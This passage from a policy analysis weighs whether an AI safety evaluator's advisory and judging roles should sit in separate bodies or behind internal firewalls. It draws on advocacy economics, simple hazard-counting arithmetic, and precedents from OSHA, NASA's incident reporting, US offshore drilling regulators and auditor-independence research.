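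Their plan also addresses a kind of self-review. People who wrote the definition of a safe model have a reason to overlook evidence that models meeting it do harm, and a separate evaluator has less reason to. Yet the split would not stop the evaluator from coaching developers to pass its tests, so keeping advice separate from judgement would require a further rule. The split also has a drawback. The researchers themselves say that the science of testing frontier models is unsettled, and the people most likely to notice that a specification has stopped working are those who test against it every week, who would not be the ones writing it.

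### Why opposed tasks can produce more information

A third argument for separation is that two bodies might learn more than one. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole gave a reason for this in *Advocates* (1999). They asked why courts and other organisations so often hear from people who argue for opposite sides, when a single neutral investigator could look for evidence on both. Their answer depends on how investigators are rewarded. An organisation often cannot tell how thoroughly an investigator has searched, so it ends up rewarding the investigator according to the decision that follows.

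Suppose a minister can tighten the limits on a model, loosen them or leave them alone. If there is a good argument on only one side, the minister moves the limits in that direction. Good arguments on both sides cancel out, and the limits stay as they are, just as they would if nobody had found anything. Assume also that a search on either side has a 40% chance of finding a good argument, and that the investigator is rewarded only if the minister changes the limits.

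An investigator who searches one side changes the decision 40% of the time. One who searches both sides changes it only when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). The second search doubles the work but raises the chance of changing the decision by only eight percentage points. If both searches succeed, the investigator may also be tempted to hide one of the arguments. Rewarding the investigator for leaving the limits alone would be no better, since someone who never searched would collect that reward every time.

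If the two searches are instead split between two advocates, each rewarded only for winning, an advocate who doesn't search never wins. One who does search wins when their own search succeeds and the opponent's fails, which happens 24% of the time (0.4 × 0.6). Searching therefore raises each advocate's chance of a reward by 24 percentage points, three times as much as the second search did for the lone investigator, so a reward one third the size is enough to get both searches done. If each search has a 60% chance of success, a lone investigator does worse by searching both sides, because the chance of changing the decision falls from 60% to 48%.

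An evaluator that both helps a developer launch safely and looks for reasons to prevent the launch resembles the lone investigator. If it does both jobs well, it may produce mixed findings that earn it little credit with anyone. A body with only one of these jobs has a clearer reason to do it thoroughly.

The theory fits AI evaluators imperfectly, though. In its model, two people gather evidence and a third makes the decision, so the separation is between the two who gather evidence. A regulator that built the case against an AI model and then ruled on it would be acting as both prosecutor and judge, which is a reason to leave the ruling to ministers or a court. Developers already argue for their own releases but lack an opponent, so the theory gives more support to creating one than to creating another adviser.

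The case for separate bodies also depends on how evaluators are rewarded. Anyone can count the jailbreaks that AISI finds, so the government can get thorough work from one body by funding AISI for finding them, regardless of the decision that follows. Advocates also hide evidence that hurts their side, which is harmless only if the other side can find it. A developer's opponent may not be able to, because the developer controls access to its model.

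### Counting hazards with two bodies

The finding and reporting rates can show when two bodies would do better than one. Take a system with 100 hazards again. An adviser finds 80 of them and the developer fixes 40, which leaves 60 in the system. An independent judge who has seen none of the adviser's work finds half of those 60 and reports 95% of what it finds. The number that somebody has either fixed or reported is then

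40 + 60 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 68.5.

A combined body that prompts the same 40 fixes has 40 unfixed hazards left on its list. To match the two separate bodies, it must report 28.5 of them, or just over 71%. Without repairs, it needed to report only about 59% of its list to match a judge working alone. Repairs remove much of the combined body's advantage because they halve its list from 80 hazards to 40 but reduce the number the independent judge can look for only from 100 to 60.

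These numbers depend on the assumptions that every repair works, every hazard matters equally, and a reported hazard counts for as much as a repaired one. They also depend on the judge being as likely to find a hazard the adviser missed as one the adviser found. For the combined body, the assumptions are that it never searches again after the repairs and that developers confide in it as freely as they would in an adviser with no power. The table shows the results of changing some of these assumptions one at a time, with the developer always fixing half of what its adviser finds.

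| Change to the example | Fixed or reported with two bodies | Reporting rate the combined body needs to match them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 71% |
| The combined body searches again and finds half of the 20 hazards it missed | 68.5 | 57% |
| The remaining hazards are harder to find, and the judge finds 30% of them | 57.1 | 43% |
| Dividing the staff leaves an adviser that finds 60 and a judge that finds 40% of the rest | 56.6 | 42% |
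| Developers confide less in the combined body, which finds only 60 | 68.5 | Cannot match: 60 at most |
| The adviser gives the judge its full file | 87.5 | Cannot match: 80 at most |

The case for separating advisers from judges is strongest where developers would hide information from a body that could judge them, and weakest where skilled testers are scarce or the remaining flaws are obscure. Both of the latter conditions are probably true of frontier AI.

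The last row is relevant to the disagreement about what the adviser should pass on. With the file, the judge knows of the 40 unfixed hazards that the adviser found and discovers another ten itself. Developers might respond by telling the adviser less. But even if the adviser then found only 50 hazards, no more than a stranger would, the total would be 72.5, still more than the 68.5 when the two bodies share nothing. Sharing does worse only if the adviser finds fewer than 42.

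That result favours people who worry about bias over those who worry about cooperation, but it depends heavily on counting a reported hazard as equal to a repaired one. If a report is worth only half as much as a repair, sharing does worse if the adviser finds fewer than 61 hazards. A developer that dislikes the arrangement might also shut out a voluntary adviser altogether.

### Staff, lost knowledge and borrowed data

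The most obvious drawback of separation is that both bodies would need skilled testers, who are in short supply. The Council on Foreign Relations researchers call such people the scarcest resource of all. A new regulator might also be short of money. When the Tony Blair Institute's paper appeared, the government had allocated £400 million to AISI until the end of the decade and £10 million to help existing regulators build up their AI skills. A new regulator with about £10 million could hire lawyers and a few scientists, but it could not repeat AISI's tests.

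Shared tools, like those the Council on Foreign Relations researchers want the industry to fund, would reduce the duplication, but they would also make the judge less independent than it appeared. If the adviser and the judge run the same tests, a developer that has fixed every problem the adviser's tests revealed will also pass the judge's tests, and both bodies will miss any problem those tests can't detect. The judge therefore needs at least some tests that neither the developer nor the adviser has seen.

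Knowledge is harder to divide between two bodies than equipment. A written file may not show which repairs fixed the cause of a flaw and which only blocked the attack that exposed it. The adviser's staff could answer the judge's questions, but the judge would still need time to understand the system. AISI spent months on OpenAI's biological safeguards, while Hassabis's plan would give a judge at most thirty days.

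A judge that can't run enough tests of its own will have to rely on the adviser's data, which brings back the self-review threat. There are cheaper remedies than a second AISI. The judge could ask for the raw test logs instead of a summary, and it could repeat a sample of the tests without telling the adviser which. Repeating tests would catch an adviser that had misreported its results. It would help less if the adviser had never run a test that might give awkward results, since the judge would find a gap in the logs and have to decide for itself whether anyone should have run the missing test.

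## The view that internal firewalls are enough, and how they have worked

Splitting an evaluator into two organisations is expensive, and people who favour firewalls think it is unnecessary. They argue that a verdict goes wrong because the judge gave the advice, read the adviser's hopeful notes, depends on the same income as the adviser or reports to the same manager. Rules can prevent each of these while both teams stay in one organisation and share its recruiters, computers and testing software.

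The saving matters most where testers are scarce. AISI could have one group of engineers help OpenAI with its safeguards and another group judge them, then swap the groups' roles for Anthropic's next model. Two separate bodies could not do this, because each body's staff would be permanently limited to either advising or judging.

### What each kind of firewall blocks

A staff firewall bars anyone who advised on a system from judging it, so engineers never evaluate their own fixes. But the evaluator may know the engineer socially and hesitate to write that a colleague's fix failed. The accountants' code also counts a colleague's earlier work as a self-review threat. Some professions have stricter rules that apply to the whole organisation. Auditors may not sell certain services to companies they audit, and European law forbids certifiers from consulting for the manufacturers they certify.

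A file firewall keeps the adviser's notes from the judge, so the judge starts with fewer assumptions than someone who has read months of friendly correspondence. But, as with two separate bodies that share nothing, the adviser may know of a danger that the judge misses. The firewall therefore needs exceptions, and much depends on who decides when they apply.

Separate budgets help when one team's income depends on the other's verdicts. If AISI's funding depended on how many developers sought its advice, harsh verdicts would cost the advisers money. A separate budget would protect the judges from that loss, but not from a developer withdrawing its models from the whole institute, since both teams need models to test.

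A firewall in the chain of command gives the advising team and the judging team separate managers, so that whoever promised a developer a quick result can't order the judging team to deliver it. But both managers ultimately answer to the same director, board or minister. Splitting the organisation in two only moves that shared authority higher, because two agencies of one government still answer to the same cabinet.

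### Investigators and judges in American agencies

Many US agencies investigate a company, accuse it of breaking the law and then decide whether it did. *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* gives the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Trade Commission as examples. Congress kept these agencies intact and created firewalls inside them through section 554(d) of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions.

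Under that section, someone who investigates or prosecutes a case for an agency may not help decide that case or a factually related one, except as a witness or lawyer in public proceedings. The official who hears the evidence may not work under anyone who investigates or prosecutes, and may not discuss a disputed fact with anybody unless all the parties have notice and a chance to take part. In *Grolier Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission*, a federal appeals court described this as an internal separation meant to minimise the unfairness of giving one agency all these functions. The section does not separate funding, and the agency keeps a single budget.

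The ban applies case by case, which suits a small staff because a lawyer can prosecute one company this year and advise on the decision about another next year. An AI evaluator could copy the rule, though it would have to decide when two cases are related. A developer's new model often inherits safeguards from its last one, so an engineer who helped repair the old model's filter probably shouldn't judge the new model either.

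Section 554(d) has two gaps that matter for AI. It exempts agency heads, so commissioners may approve a complaint and later rule on it. It also exempts decisions on initial licences, which are the nearest equivalent to deciding whether a developer may release a new model.

The Supreme Court considered how much separation the Constitution itself demands in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). Wisconsin's medical board had investigated a doctor and planned a hearing on whether to suspend his licence, but a lower court had stopped it. The justices ruled that combining investigation and judgement does not by itself create an unconstitutional risk of bias. Under *Withrow*, the same board members could investigate the doctor and then judge him, so the Constitution demands less separation of staff than section 554(d) does. The court was stricter in *Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016), where it held that a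 judge should not have sat in a case in which he had earlier made an important decision as a prosecutor. *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* notes that this ruling did not address agencies but raises a substantial question about them.

In both cases the law was meant to protect the accused from a judge who might be too harsh. The worry about AI evaluators is that they will be too lenient with developers they have helped, and no developer would sue over that. *Withrow* makes it easier to defend an evaluator that both advises and judges in an American court, but it doesn't address whether the public could rely on that evaluator's verdicts.

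### Advice and inspection in American workplaces

A closer parallel is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces and fines employers. It also funds a free consultation programme, in which an expert visits a business at its request, points out hazards and explains how to fix them. The programme gives priority to small employers in dangerous industries, and its consultants can't issue citations or propose fines.

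State governments employ the consultants. OSHA's parent agency, the Department of Labor, had barred its own staff from consulting at workplaces, according to *Labor Needs To Manage Its Workplace Consultation Program Better* (1978), a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. In many states the inspectors are federal, so the adviser and the judge work for different governments. Other states, including Washington, both consult and inspect, and only these states test a firewall inside one body.

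OSHA's *Relationship to enforcement* regulation sets up the firewall. Consultants must have their own managers, and in states with their own inspectors, those managers must be separate from the ones running inspections. Inspectors may not use the consultant's file, or even learn which employers asked for help, except in listed circumstances. The consultant's advice does not bind an inspector, who can penalise an employer for a hazard that the consultant overlooked. This last rule directly addresses the self-review threat, because no inspector has to defend what the consultant said.

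Employers also gain some protection from inspection. Routine inspections have to wait from the opening meeting of a visit until the last deadline for repairs, but inspectors can still respond to an imminent danger, a death or a complaint. An employer that repairs every hazard and runs a good safety programme can stay off the routine inspection list for at least a year. The consultants therefore act as judges to a small extent, because a favourable report can spare an employer an inspection.

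The state must report an employer to enforcement staff, who can then see the file, if the employer refuses to remove an imminent danger or does not correct a serious hazard by the agreed deadline. Employers accept this condition when they ask for help, according to OSHA's *On-site Consultation Supporting Statement* (2018). Inspectors can also obtain the consultant's report if they have independent reason to believe that the employer left a serious hazard in place, created it again or lied to get into the programme.

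In 1999 OSHA proposed widening these exceptions by requiring states to hand over a consultant's report whenever inspectors asked for it in a relevant case. OSHA's final rule, *Consultation Agreements* (2000), reports that many employers said they would stop using the service without a promise of confidentiality, and that several commenters feared the programme would collapse. OSHA had expected inspectors' requests to be extremely rare, but it withdrew the proposal and kept the exceptions narrow.

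So nobody found out whether employers would have left. Employers had an interest in predicting the worst, and they seem to have exaggerated another of their fears. The same rules made them post a list of serious hazards for workers to read, and many said this would undermine a confidential service. But some states already required employers to post or share the findings, and had seen no harm to their programmes.

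Fear of inspectors also seems to lead employers to seek out the consultants. GAO's *OSHA Should Strengthen the Management of Its Consultation Program* (2001) identified pending enforcement as a key factor in whether employers took part, as supporters of a single body would expect. The firewall may also encourage employers to take part by making it safe to talk to the consultant.

### Warnings that never reached the inspectors

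The firewall's weak point was the exception for serious hazards. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Consultation Program Does Not Ensure Worker Safety* (2007) examined three years of visits in Minnesota, Pennsylvania and Virginia. Consultants found 28,169 serious hazards, which employers corrected. But when employers missed deadlines for correcting hazards, officials seldom referred them for enforcement, and seldom made sure that workers had temporary protection before granting more time.

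OSHA replied that employers had corrected most serious hazards on time, and that the apparent lack of temporary protection was largely missing paperwork. The inspector general accepted the first point but said that the remaining hazards still put workers at risk, and that without records OSHA could not know whether employers had protected those workers. GAO had already found in 1978 that there was little assurance the programme got serious hazards corrected.

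Consultants could easily avoid referring employers, because they set the deadlines for correcting hazards and their managers could extend them. Under OSHA's *Consultation Policies and Procedures Manual Chapter 7* (2006), an employer asking for an extension had to show that it had tried in good faith to correct the hazard, that the delay was beyond its control and that it was protecting workers in the meantime. OSHA's performance measure did little to discourage extensions. It counted a correction as timely if it came within 14 days of the deadline, including any extension, even if workers had been exposed to the hazard for months.

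A little arithmetic shows how much a neglected exception costs. Suppose that an AI developer has left ten serious hazards unrepaired, all of them known to its adviser. A judge on the other side of a file firewall finds half of them and reports 95% of those, or 4.75. If the adviser refers two of the ten, and the judge looks for the other eight, the total is

2 + 8 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 5.8.

If the adviser refers all ten, it is ten. So an exception that advisers use a fifth of the time is only slightly better than none, even if the judge acts on every referral.

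### Injuries after advice and after inspection

Foley, Fan and colleagues (2012), researchers at Washington State's labour department, compared injury claims after consultations and after inspections in *The impact of regulatory enforcement and consultation visits on workers' compensation claims*. They studied visits from 1999 to 2008 to firms with one location and at least ten full-time workers, and adjusted for each firm's industry, size and earlier claims. Claims for lost working time fell by 4% after inspections, relative to firms without an inspection. The effect was larger where inspectors issued a citation, with a 20% fall in claims other than those for strains and similar injuries. The evidence on consultations was less certain, and the researchers said only that consultations might have similar results.

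Foley (2025) updated the comparison in *DOSH Compliance Effectiveness in Washington State, 2022-2023*. The study followed claims at 17,999 employers from the year of any visit to the next. Each employer had one location, at least five full-time workers and no visit in the previous two years. Results differed greatly between fixed sites, such as factories, and industries where the workplace moves, such as construction. Results also vary considerably from year to year, so Foley treats averages over five annual studies as the better guide.

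| Change in claims rate after the visit, average for 2019–2023 | Fixed sites | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| No visit | −1.2% | −3.1% |
| Inspection | −21.8% | −6.8% |
| Consultation | −21.3% | +13.8% |

At fixed sites, consultations, which offer advice without penalties, did about as well as inspections overall but worse on the injuries that safety rules are most likely to cover. Excluding strains and similar injuries, for which Washington has no specific rule, Foley found that claims fell by 20.8% after inspections but only 10.7% after consultations.

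The employers who asked for advice were volunteers and may have been about to improve anyway. Only 101 of the employers in the latest year had a consultation, compared with 427 that had an inspection. Only 42 of the consultations were outside fixed sites, so much of the 13.8% rise may be due to chance. Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *Effectiveness of Compliance Activities* estimates that the selection rules allow the researchers to evaluate about 15% of all visits.

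All the visits also took place under the same firewall, so the figures can't show whether the advice would have been worse, or the inspections softer, if the same people had done both. They do suggest that a body that can punish can also give useful advice through a separate team. Some research suggests that the two activities work best together. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* reports an American study in which inspections combined with consultations might have reduced deaths more than inspections alone, and two others in which managers adopted more safety measures when a consultation followed the inspection. These findings support a firewall that still allows both teams to work with the same employer.

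### Why pilots report to NASA

Aviation regulators first promised leniency, then found they needed a separate organisation. According to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), the National Transportation Safety Board's accident investigators recommended a system for reporting dangerous incidents after a Boeing 727 crashed in December 1974. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them, set one up within months.

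In May 1975, the FAA tried to make it safe for people to report incidents. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, a NASA paper, describes how the agency offered to waive disciplinary action against people who reported an incident promptly, unless it involved an accident, a crime, reckless flying, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. But people are reluctant to admit mistakes to an authority that can discipline or fine them, whatever it promises.

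In April 1976 the FAA therefore handed the reports to NASA, the space agency, which had experts on human error and no power over pilots' licences. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System depends on both agencies. NASA receives the reports, removes anything that identifies the people involved, analyses the rest and warns the authorities about hazards. The FAA pays for the system and protects those who report from fines and action against their licences. The FAA calls this immunity limited, and requires a report within ten days of the incident. The FAA may not ask NASA for anything that could identify someone, and NASA may not supply it.

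Reports grew from about 3,000 a year to 32,000 by 1997, most of them from pilots. This growth is weak evidence about the firewall because the system also became better known over those two decades. The figures also don't compare NASA's first years with the FAA's brief attempt to run the system alone. A better clue is how much pilots cared about the details. AOPA, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, reports an official's view that the legislation built trust by naming NASA as the recipient of the reports, rather than an unspecified third party. Pilots also cared about the immunity. When the FAA proposed changes in 1979, the association's president told Congress that removing the immunity would be a return to ignorance.

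The system would be hard to adapt to AI developers. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among thousands, and a report of a hazard is still useful without the name. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a judge who read about a flaw in a particular kind of filter could probably guess whose it was. A regulator also needs to know which model has the flaw to stop its launch. A similar reporting system could spread lessons about common weaknesses among developers, but somebody else would have to decide whether each model was safe.

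### When governments gave up on one body

The United States has twice broken up a regulator that also had an interest in the industry's growth. The first was the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power while licensing reactors. It kept its regulatory staff apart from its developers, but both answered to the same commissioners. Congress abolished it in 1974, giving licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to another agency. After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old enthusiasm for promotion still influenced the new regulator.

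The US split its offshore drilling agency into several bodies and has since reversed most of that split. From 1982 the Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated safety. In April 2010 a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. According to *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, a statement from the environmental group NRDC, an independent commission found that keeping leasing and safety regulation together had created dangerous conflicts of interest.

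The department first moved revenue collection to a separate office. In 2011 it divided the rest between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leases and environmental reviews, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which handled inspections. Leasing officials no longer managed the inspectors. But both bureaus belonged to the same department, and their regional offices shared locations in New Orleans, California and Alaska.

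On 10 July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order reuniting the two bureaus as the Marine Minerals Administration. The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* says the split had duplicated managers and computer systems for a partly overlapping workforce. It adds that reviews of the disaster mainly blamed the companies' operational failures, not the old regulator's structure. The safety rules adopted since 2010, including stronger standards for the valves that seal a well in an emergency, remain in force. The revenue office stays separate to avoid a conflict of interest.

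The argument about blame is weaker than the one about cost. Companies can cause a blowout while a conflicted regulator misses the chance to prevent it, so the companies' failures don't clear the regulator. By keeping the revenue office separate, the department also concedes that an agency's structure can create conflicts. It is in effect arguing that collecting revenue creates a worse conflict than leasing does. That may be true, but according to the order, the merger is also expected to advance the administration's energy dominance priorities, which gives the new body's leaders a reason to favour drilling.

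*Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that former investigators of the old system warned the merger could harm safety and environmental oversight. Two days before Burgum signed the order, senior Democrats asked GAO to examine whether the merger could weaken oversight, according to the Office of Rep. Jared Huffman's *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (2026). Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), said that people had discussed reunification ever since the split, and attributed the decision to efficiency rather than pressure from the oil industry.

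Accident records can't settle the matter for either side. Blowouts on that scale are rare, and the government tightened its safety rules in the same years that it split the regulator, so a good safety record since 2010 could be due to either change. The merged body may still get a firewall. Burgum's order gives the body's director nine months to establish clear internal lines of authority for safety and environmental enforcement, but it doesn't require separate managers for inspectors and leasing officials.

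### What makes a firewall hold

A government can easily remove a separation that rests on an official's order. In the offshore case, one secretary created the two bureaus and another merged them. The workplace firewall has lasted longer and has a firmer legal basis. Congress wrote the consultation programme into law in 1998, and when OSHA wanted to give inspectors more access to the programme's files, it had to publish the plan and let employers and states object. If AISI drew up its own firewall, or a minister ordered one, a later director or minister could drop it when a difficult verdict was due.

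A firewall also needs to let urgent warnings through even when the adviser is unwilling to spoil a good relationship. In workplace safety, the rules on referral were clear, but the consultants who applied them could give employers more time instead of referring them. An AI evaluator could make referral automatic. If a developer had not fixed a serious jailbreak by an agreed date, the finding would go to the judges, and only someone outside the advisory team could extend the deadline. Developers would know this before they asked for help, as American employers do, and some would probably confide less.

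Even then, somebody outside both teams has to check. An inspector general uncovered the poor record on referrals by going through the files, which the inspectors themselves were not allowed to see. An AI evaluator would need an auditor with access to the advisers' notes, the judges' reports and the developer's repairs. The auditor would need enough technical skill to recognise a serious flaw that nobody had referred, and so would have to come from the same small pool of experts as the advisers and judges.

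## Does advising a firm bias later judgement of it? Evidence from company audits and bank supervision

The arguments for firewalls and for separate bodies both assume that people who have advised a company judge it more gently afterwards. In the earlier model, this means that advice lowers the reporting rate. Company auditing is a good place to look for this effect because accounting firms spent decades selling consulting to the companies they audited, and some sold far more than others. Bank supervision is another because examiners tell a bank's managers what to improve and also rate the bank.

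### Enron and the ban on selling advice

The American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for consulting, according to The Globalist's *Enron Engulfs America*. That made it Andersen's second-largest American client. Andersen had already been lenient with Enron. It had treated adjustments to the company's 1997 accounts as immaterial, although they came to nearly half of that year's net income.

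In February 2001 Andersen staff met to discuss their client Enron, including the conflict of interest of its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, who was earning money from a partnership that did business with Enron. Fox News (2015) reports that the staff thought Andersen could manage the risks, and estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year. By the end of the year Enron had lowered its reported past profits by about $650 million and filed for bankruptcy.

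In 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, tried to limit such consulting. Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, sent the SEC a letter defending Andersen's double role. He argued that it served investors because Enron's business was so complex and changed so fast. Supporters of a dual role for AI evaluators make much the same argument. According to *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), Andersen's lead partner on the Enron audit had written Lay's letter. Forty-six members of Congress also questioned the SEC's plan, and the SEC settled for making companies disclose what they paid their auditors for audits and for other services.

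Congress went further in 2002, after Enron and another Andersen client, WorldCom, had collapsed. Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars accountants from selling certain services to a listed company while they audit it. They may not keep the company's books, design or install its financial information systems, value its assets, do its actuarial work or run its internal audit. They also may not act as its managers, recruiters, brokers, investment advisers or investment bankers, or provide legal and other expert services unrelated to the audit. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises auditors and can ban additional services.

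Many of the banned services produce work that the auditor would later have to check. A firm that had valued a company's factories, for instance, would be auditing its own valuation. Other advice remains legal if the company's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, approves it in advance. The most important example is tax advice, which is not on the list of prohibited services, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* required the committee's approval for every service, including the audit itself. The oversight board can also exempt firms from the ban case by case.

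The ban applies to each client separately, so an accounting firm can still sell consulting to companies it doesn't audit. For a company it does audit, the ban covers the whole firm. Under a similar rule, AISI could not judge a safeguard it had helped OpenAI design, even if different engineers did the judging. Accounting firms have not always obeyed the ban. *Auditor Independence* (2024) recounts that in 2019 the SEC accused PricewaterhouseCoopers of breaking the independence rules by providing prohibited services in 19 pieces of work for 15 listed companies.

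Enron is weak evidence that advice in particular caused the leniency. Andersen also earned about $25 million a year from Enron for work other than consulting, so it would have had a reason to please Enron even if it had never advised the company. Researchers needed to compare many companies to find out whether advising a company makes auditors more lenient.

### What the studies of consulting fees found

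In *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management* (2002), Frankel, Johnson and Nelson compared the fees that companies disclosed under the SEC's rule in the first half of 2001 with signs that managers had manipulated profits. One sign is a profit that only just meets or beats analysts' forecasts. Another is unusually large discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends more on managers' estimates than on cash received or paid.

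Companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit services showed more of both signs, while companies that paid more for the audit itself showed fewer. Higher non-audit fees were also associated with lower share values when companies disclosed them, so investors seem to have seen a problem too.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied going-concern opinions, in which auditors warn that a company may not survive the coming year. An auditor who wanted to keep a struggling client happy would be reluctant to issue one. Among financially distressed companies, the researchers found no significant link between the auditor's willingness to give a warning and non-audit fees, audit fees or total fees. The results held when they allowed for the possibility that fees and warnings affect each other. They thought that market incentives,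 such as the fear of losing a good reputation, might outweigh what an auditor gains by pleasing a client.

Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, studied restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published. They compared the detailed fees that companies paid their auditors, matching companies that restated their accounts for 1995 to 2000 with similar companies that did not. Fees for designing financial information systems and for internal audit work had no significant link with restatements, although Congress had banned both services. Companies that paid more for unspecified other services restated somewhat more often, while those that bought more tax advice restated less often.

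The tax result fits the accounting profession's main defence of the dual role, which Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange describe: knowledge from other services can carry over into the audit. An accountant who prepares a company's tax return learns which subsidiaries make money, which deductions are doubtful and how managers arrive at their estimates, so the same firm's auditors know where to look for errors. But careful companies might be more likely to buy tax advice from their auditors, in which case the advice itself may not have prevented any errors.

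The three studies disagree partly because their measures have different faults. A fast-growing company may have large accruals and also buy a lot of consulting without manipulating anything. Counting restatements misses errors that nobody discovered. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* points out that studies may find no link because measures such as accruals and going-concern opinions are too weak to detect one.

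Even perfect data on errors in published accounts would show only the product of how often auditors find errors and how often they report the ones they find. So if researchers see no difference between auditors who advise their clients and those who don't, advice may have had no effect, or it may have made the advisers both better informed and more lenient.

Going-concern opinions come closer to measuring the reporting rate alone. A company's distress usually shows in its figures, so the auditor mostly has to decide whether to report it. DeFond and colleagues found no effect on this measure, but Geiger and colleagues later found that Australian auditors with higher non-audit fees gave fewer warnings. This could mean that the auditors were lenient, or that they knew their clients well enough to see which ones would survive.

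Advice can also do harm by taking up the auditor's time. Notre Dame Business' *Shifting Fees and Increasing Restatements* describes a study of 561 American audit offices from 2004 to 2013, after the ban. As audit fees fell, accounting firms focused more on selling other services, and their clients' restatements increased. The auditors might have been biased, or they might have had less attention to give to audits. An AI institute whose engineers spent most of the week helping developers could have the same problem, which would lower its finding rate.

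All of this research measures advice by its price, so it can't separate the effect of giving advice from the effect of being paid for it. Someone who sells a company $27 million of consulting has a large income to protect as well as advice to defend. If the money explains the harmful effects, the studies exaggerate the danger of both advising and judging for publicly funded evaluators such as AISI.

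### Bias that auditors don't notice

Moore and colleagues believe that most biased auditors sincerely think they are being fair, and so would not write an email admitting to a dishonest audit. For this reason, they think SEC commissioners were looking for the wrong evidence at hearings in 2000, where lobbyists for the accounting industry argued that nobody had produced a single audit that consulting had tainted.

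Their explanation draws on psychological experiments. People with a stake in a conclusion pay more attention to evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more critically, even when they are trying to be impartial. Professional training doesn't prevent this. People are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. That is a problem for auditors, who mostly approve or reject accounts their clients have prepared.

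Moore and colleagues suggest that serious failures build up over several years. In the first year, an auditor accepts a barely permissible accounting practice. The next year, the client goes slightly past what is permitted, and the auditor says nothing because objecting would raise doubts about the earlier decision. In the third year, the auditor approves a clear breach and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, both are hiding what they have done. An AI evaluator could follow the same path if it accepted a filter with a known weakness in one model and then had to judge the same filter in the next model.

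In this account the auditor is defending an earlier verdict, so even evaluators who have never given advice face the danger. Advice would add to it, because the evaluator would also be defending the fixes it had recommended. But Moore and colleagues offer the four-year slide as a hypothesis about how Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts, and they have no record of what an auditor was thinking from year to year.

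In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) provide more direct evidence that the bias is sincere. They found that a connection with an interested party swayed people's judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public ones, so they seem to have believed what they said. But the result concerns taking a side, and helping somebody repair a fault may create a weaker attachment.

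Disclosing a conflict of interest rarely corrects sincere bias, because auditors who believe they are fair see nothing in their own judgement to correct. Moore and colleagues cite research in which advisers became more willing to give biased advice once they knew the recipient was aware of their conflict. Recipients also struggle to discount such advice, because advice influences people even when they know it is meant to manipulate them and try to resist. If AISI announced that it had helped design a filter and then declared the filter strong, a minister would know to be cautious but not how much to discount the verdict.

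Moore and colleagues suggest that it might work better to make auditors answer to people whose expertise they respect and whose opinions they can't predict. Auditors usually answer to clients and bosses whose wishes are obvious, so they look for reasons to go along with them. Andersen had an internal group of experts on professional standards who could have filled this role. The group made recommendations about the Enron account, but the firm's most senior managers overruled it, which a firewall between staff would not have prevented.

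Another accounting scholar, Nelson, replied that people should trust the profession and collect more data before reforming it. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006), Bazerman, Moore and colleagues answered that doing nothing was riskier than reform. They disagree largely about which side should have to prove its case. Nelson's position is reasonable if reform would be costly and hard to reverse, but unconscious bias leaves so little evidence that clear proof might never come.

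### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Moore and colleagues also discuss a proposal in which companies would buy insurance against being sued over inaccurate accounts, and the insurers, who would have to pay for errors, would choose the auditors. Nobody has tried this on American companies, but Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a similar idea on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, in a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

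Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat had had to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent the regulator a report. The rules limited how many plants a team could audit and let the regulator disqualify auditors for inaccurate reports. Even so, the plants, the auditors and the regulator agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

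The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for a reformed system. The other half went on hiring their own auditors as before. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one.
2. A central pool paid each auditor 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit, regardless of what the auditor reported.
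3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this might happen but not where.
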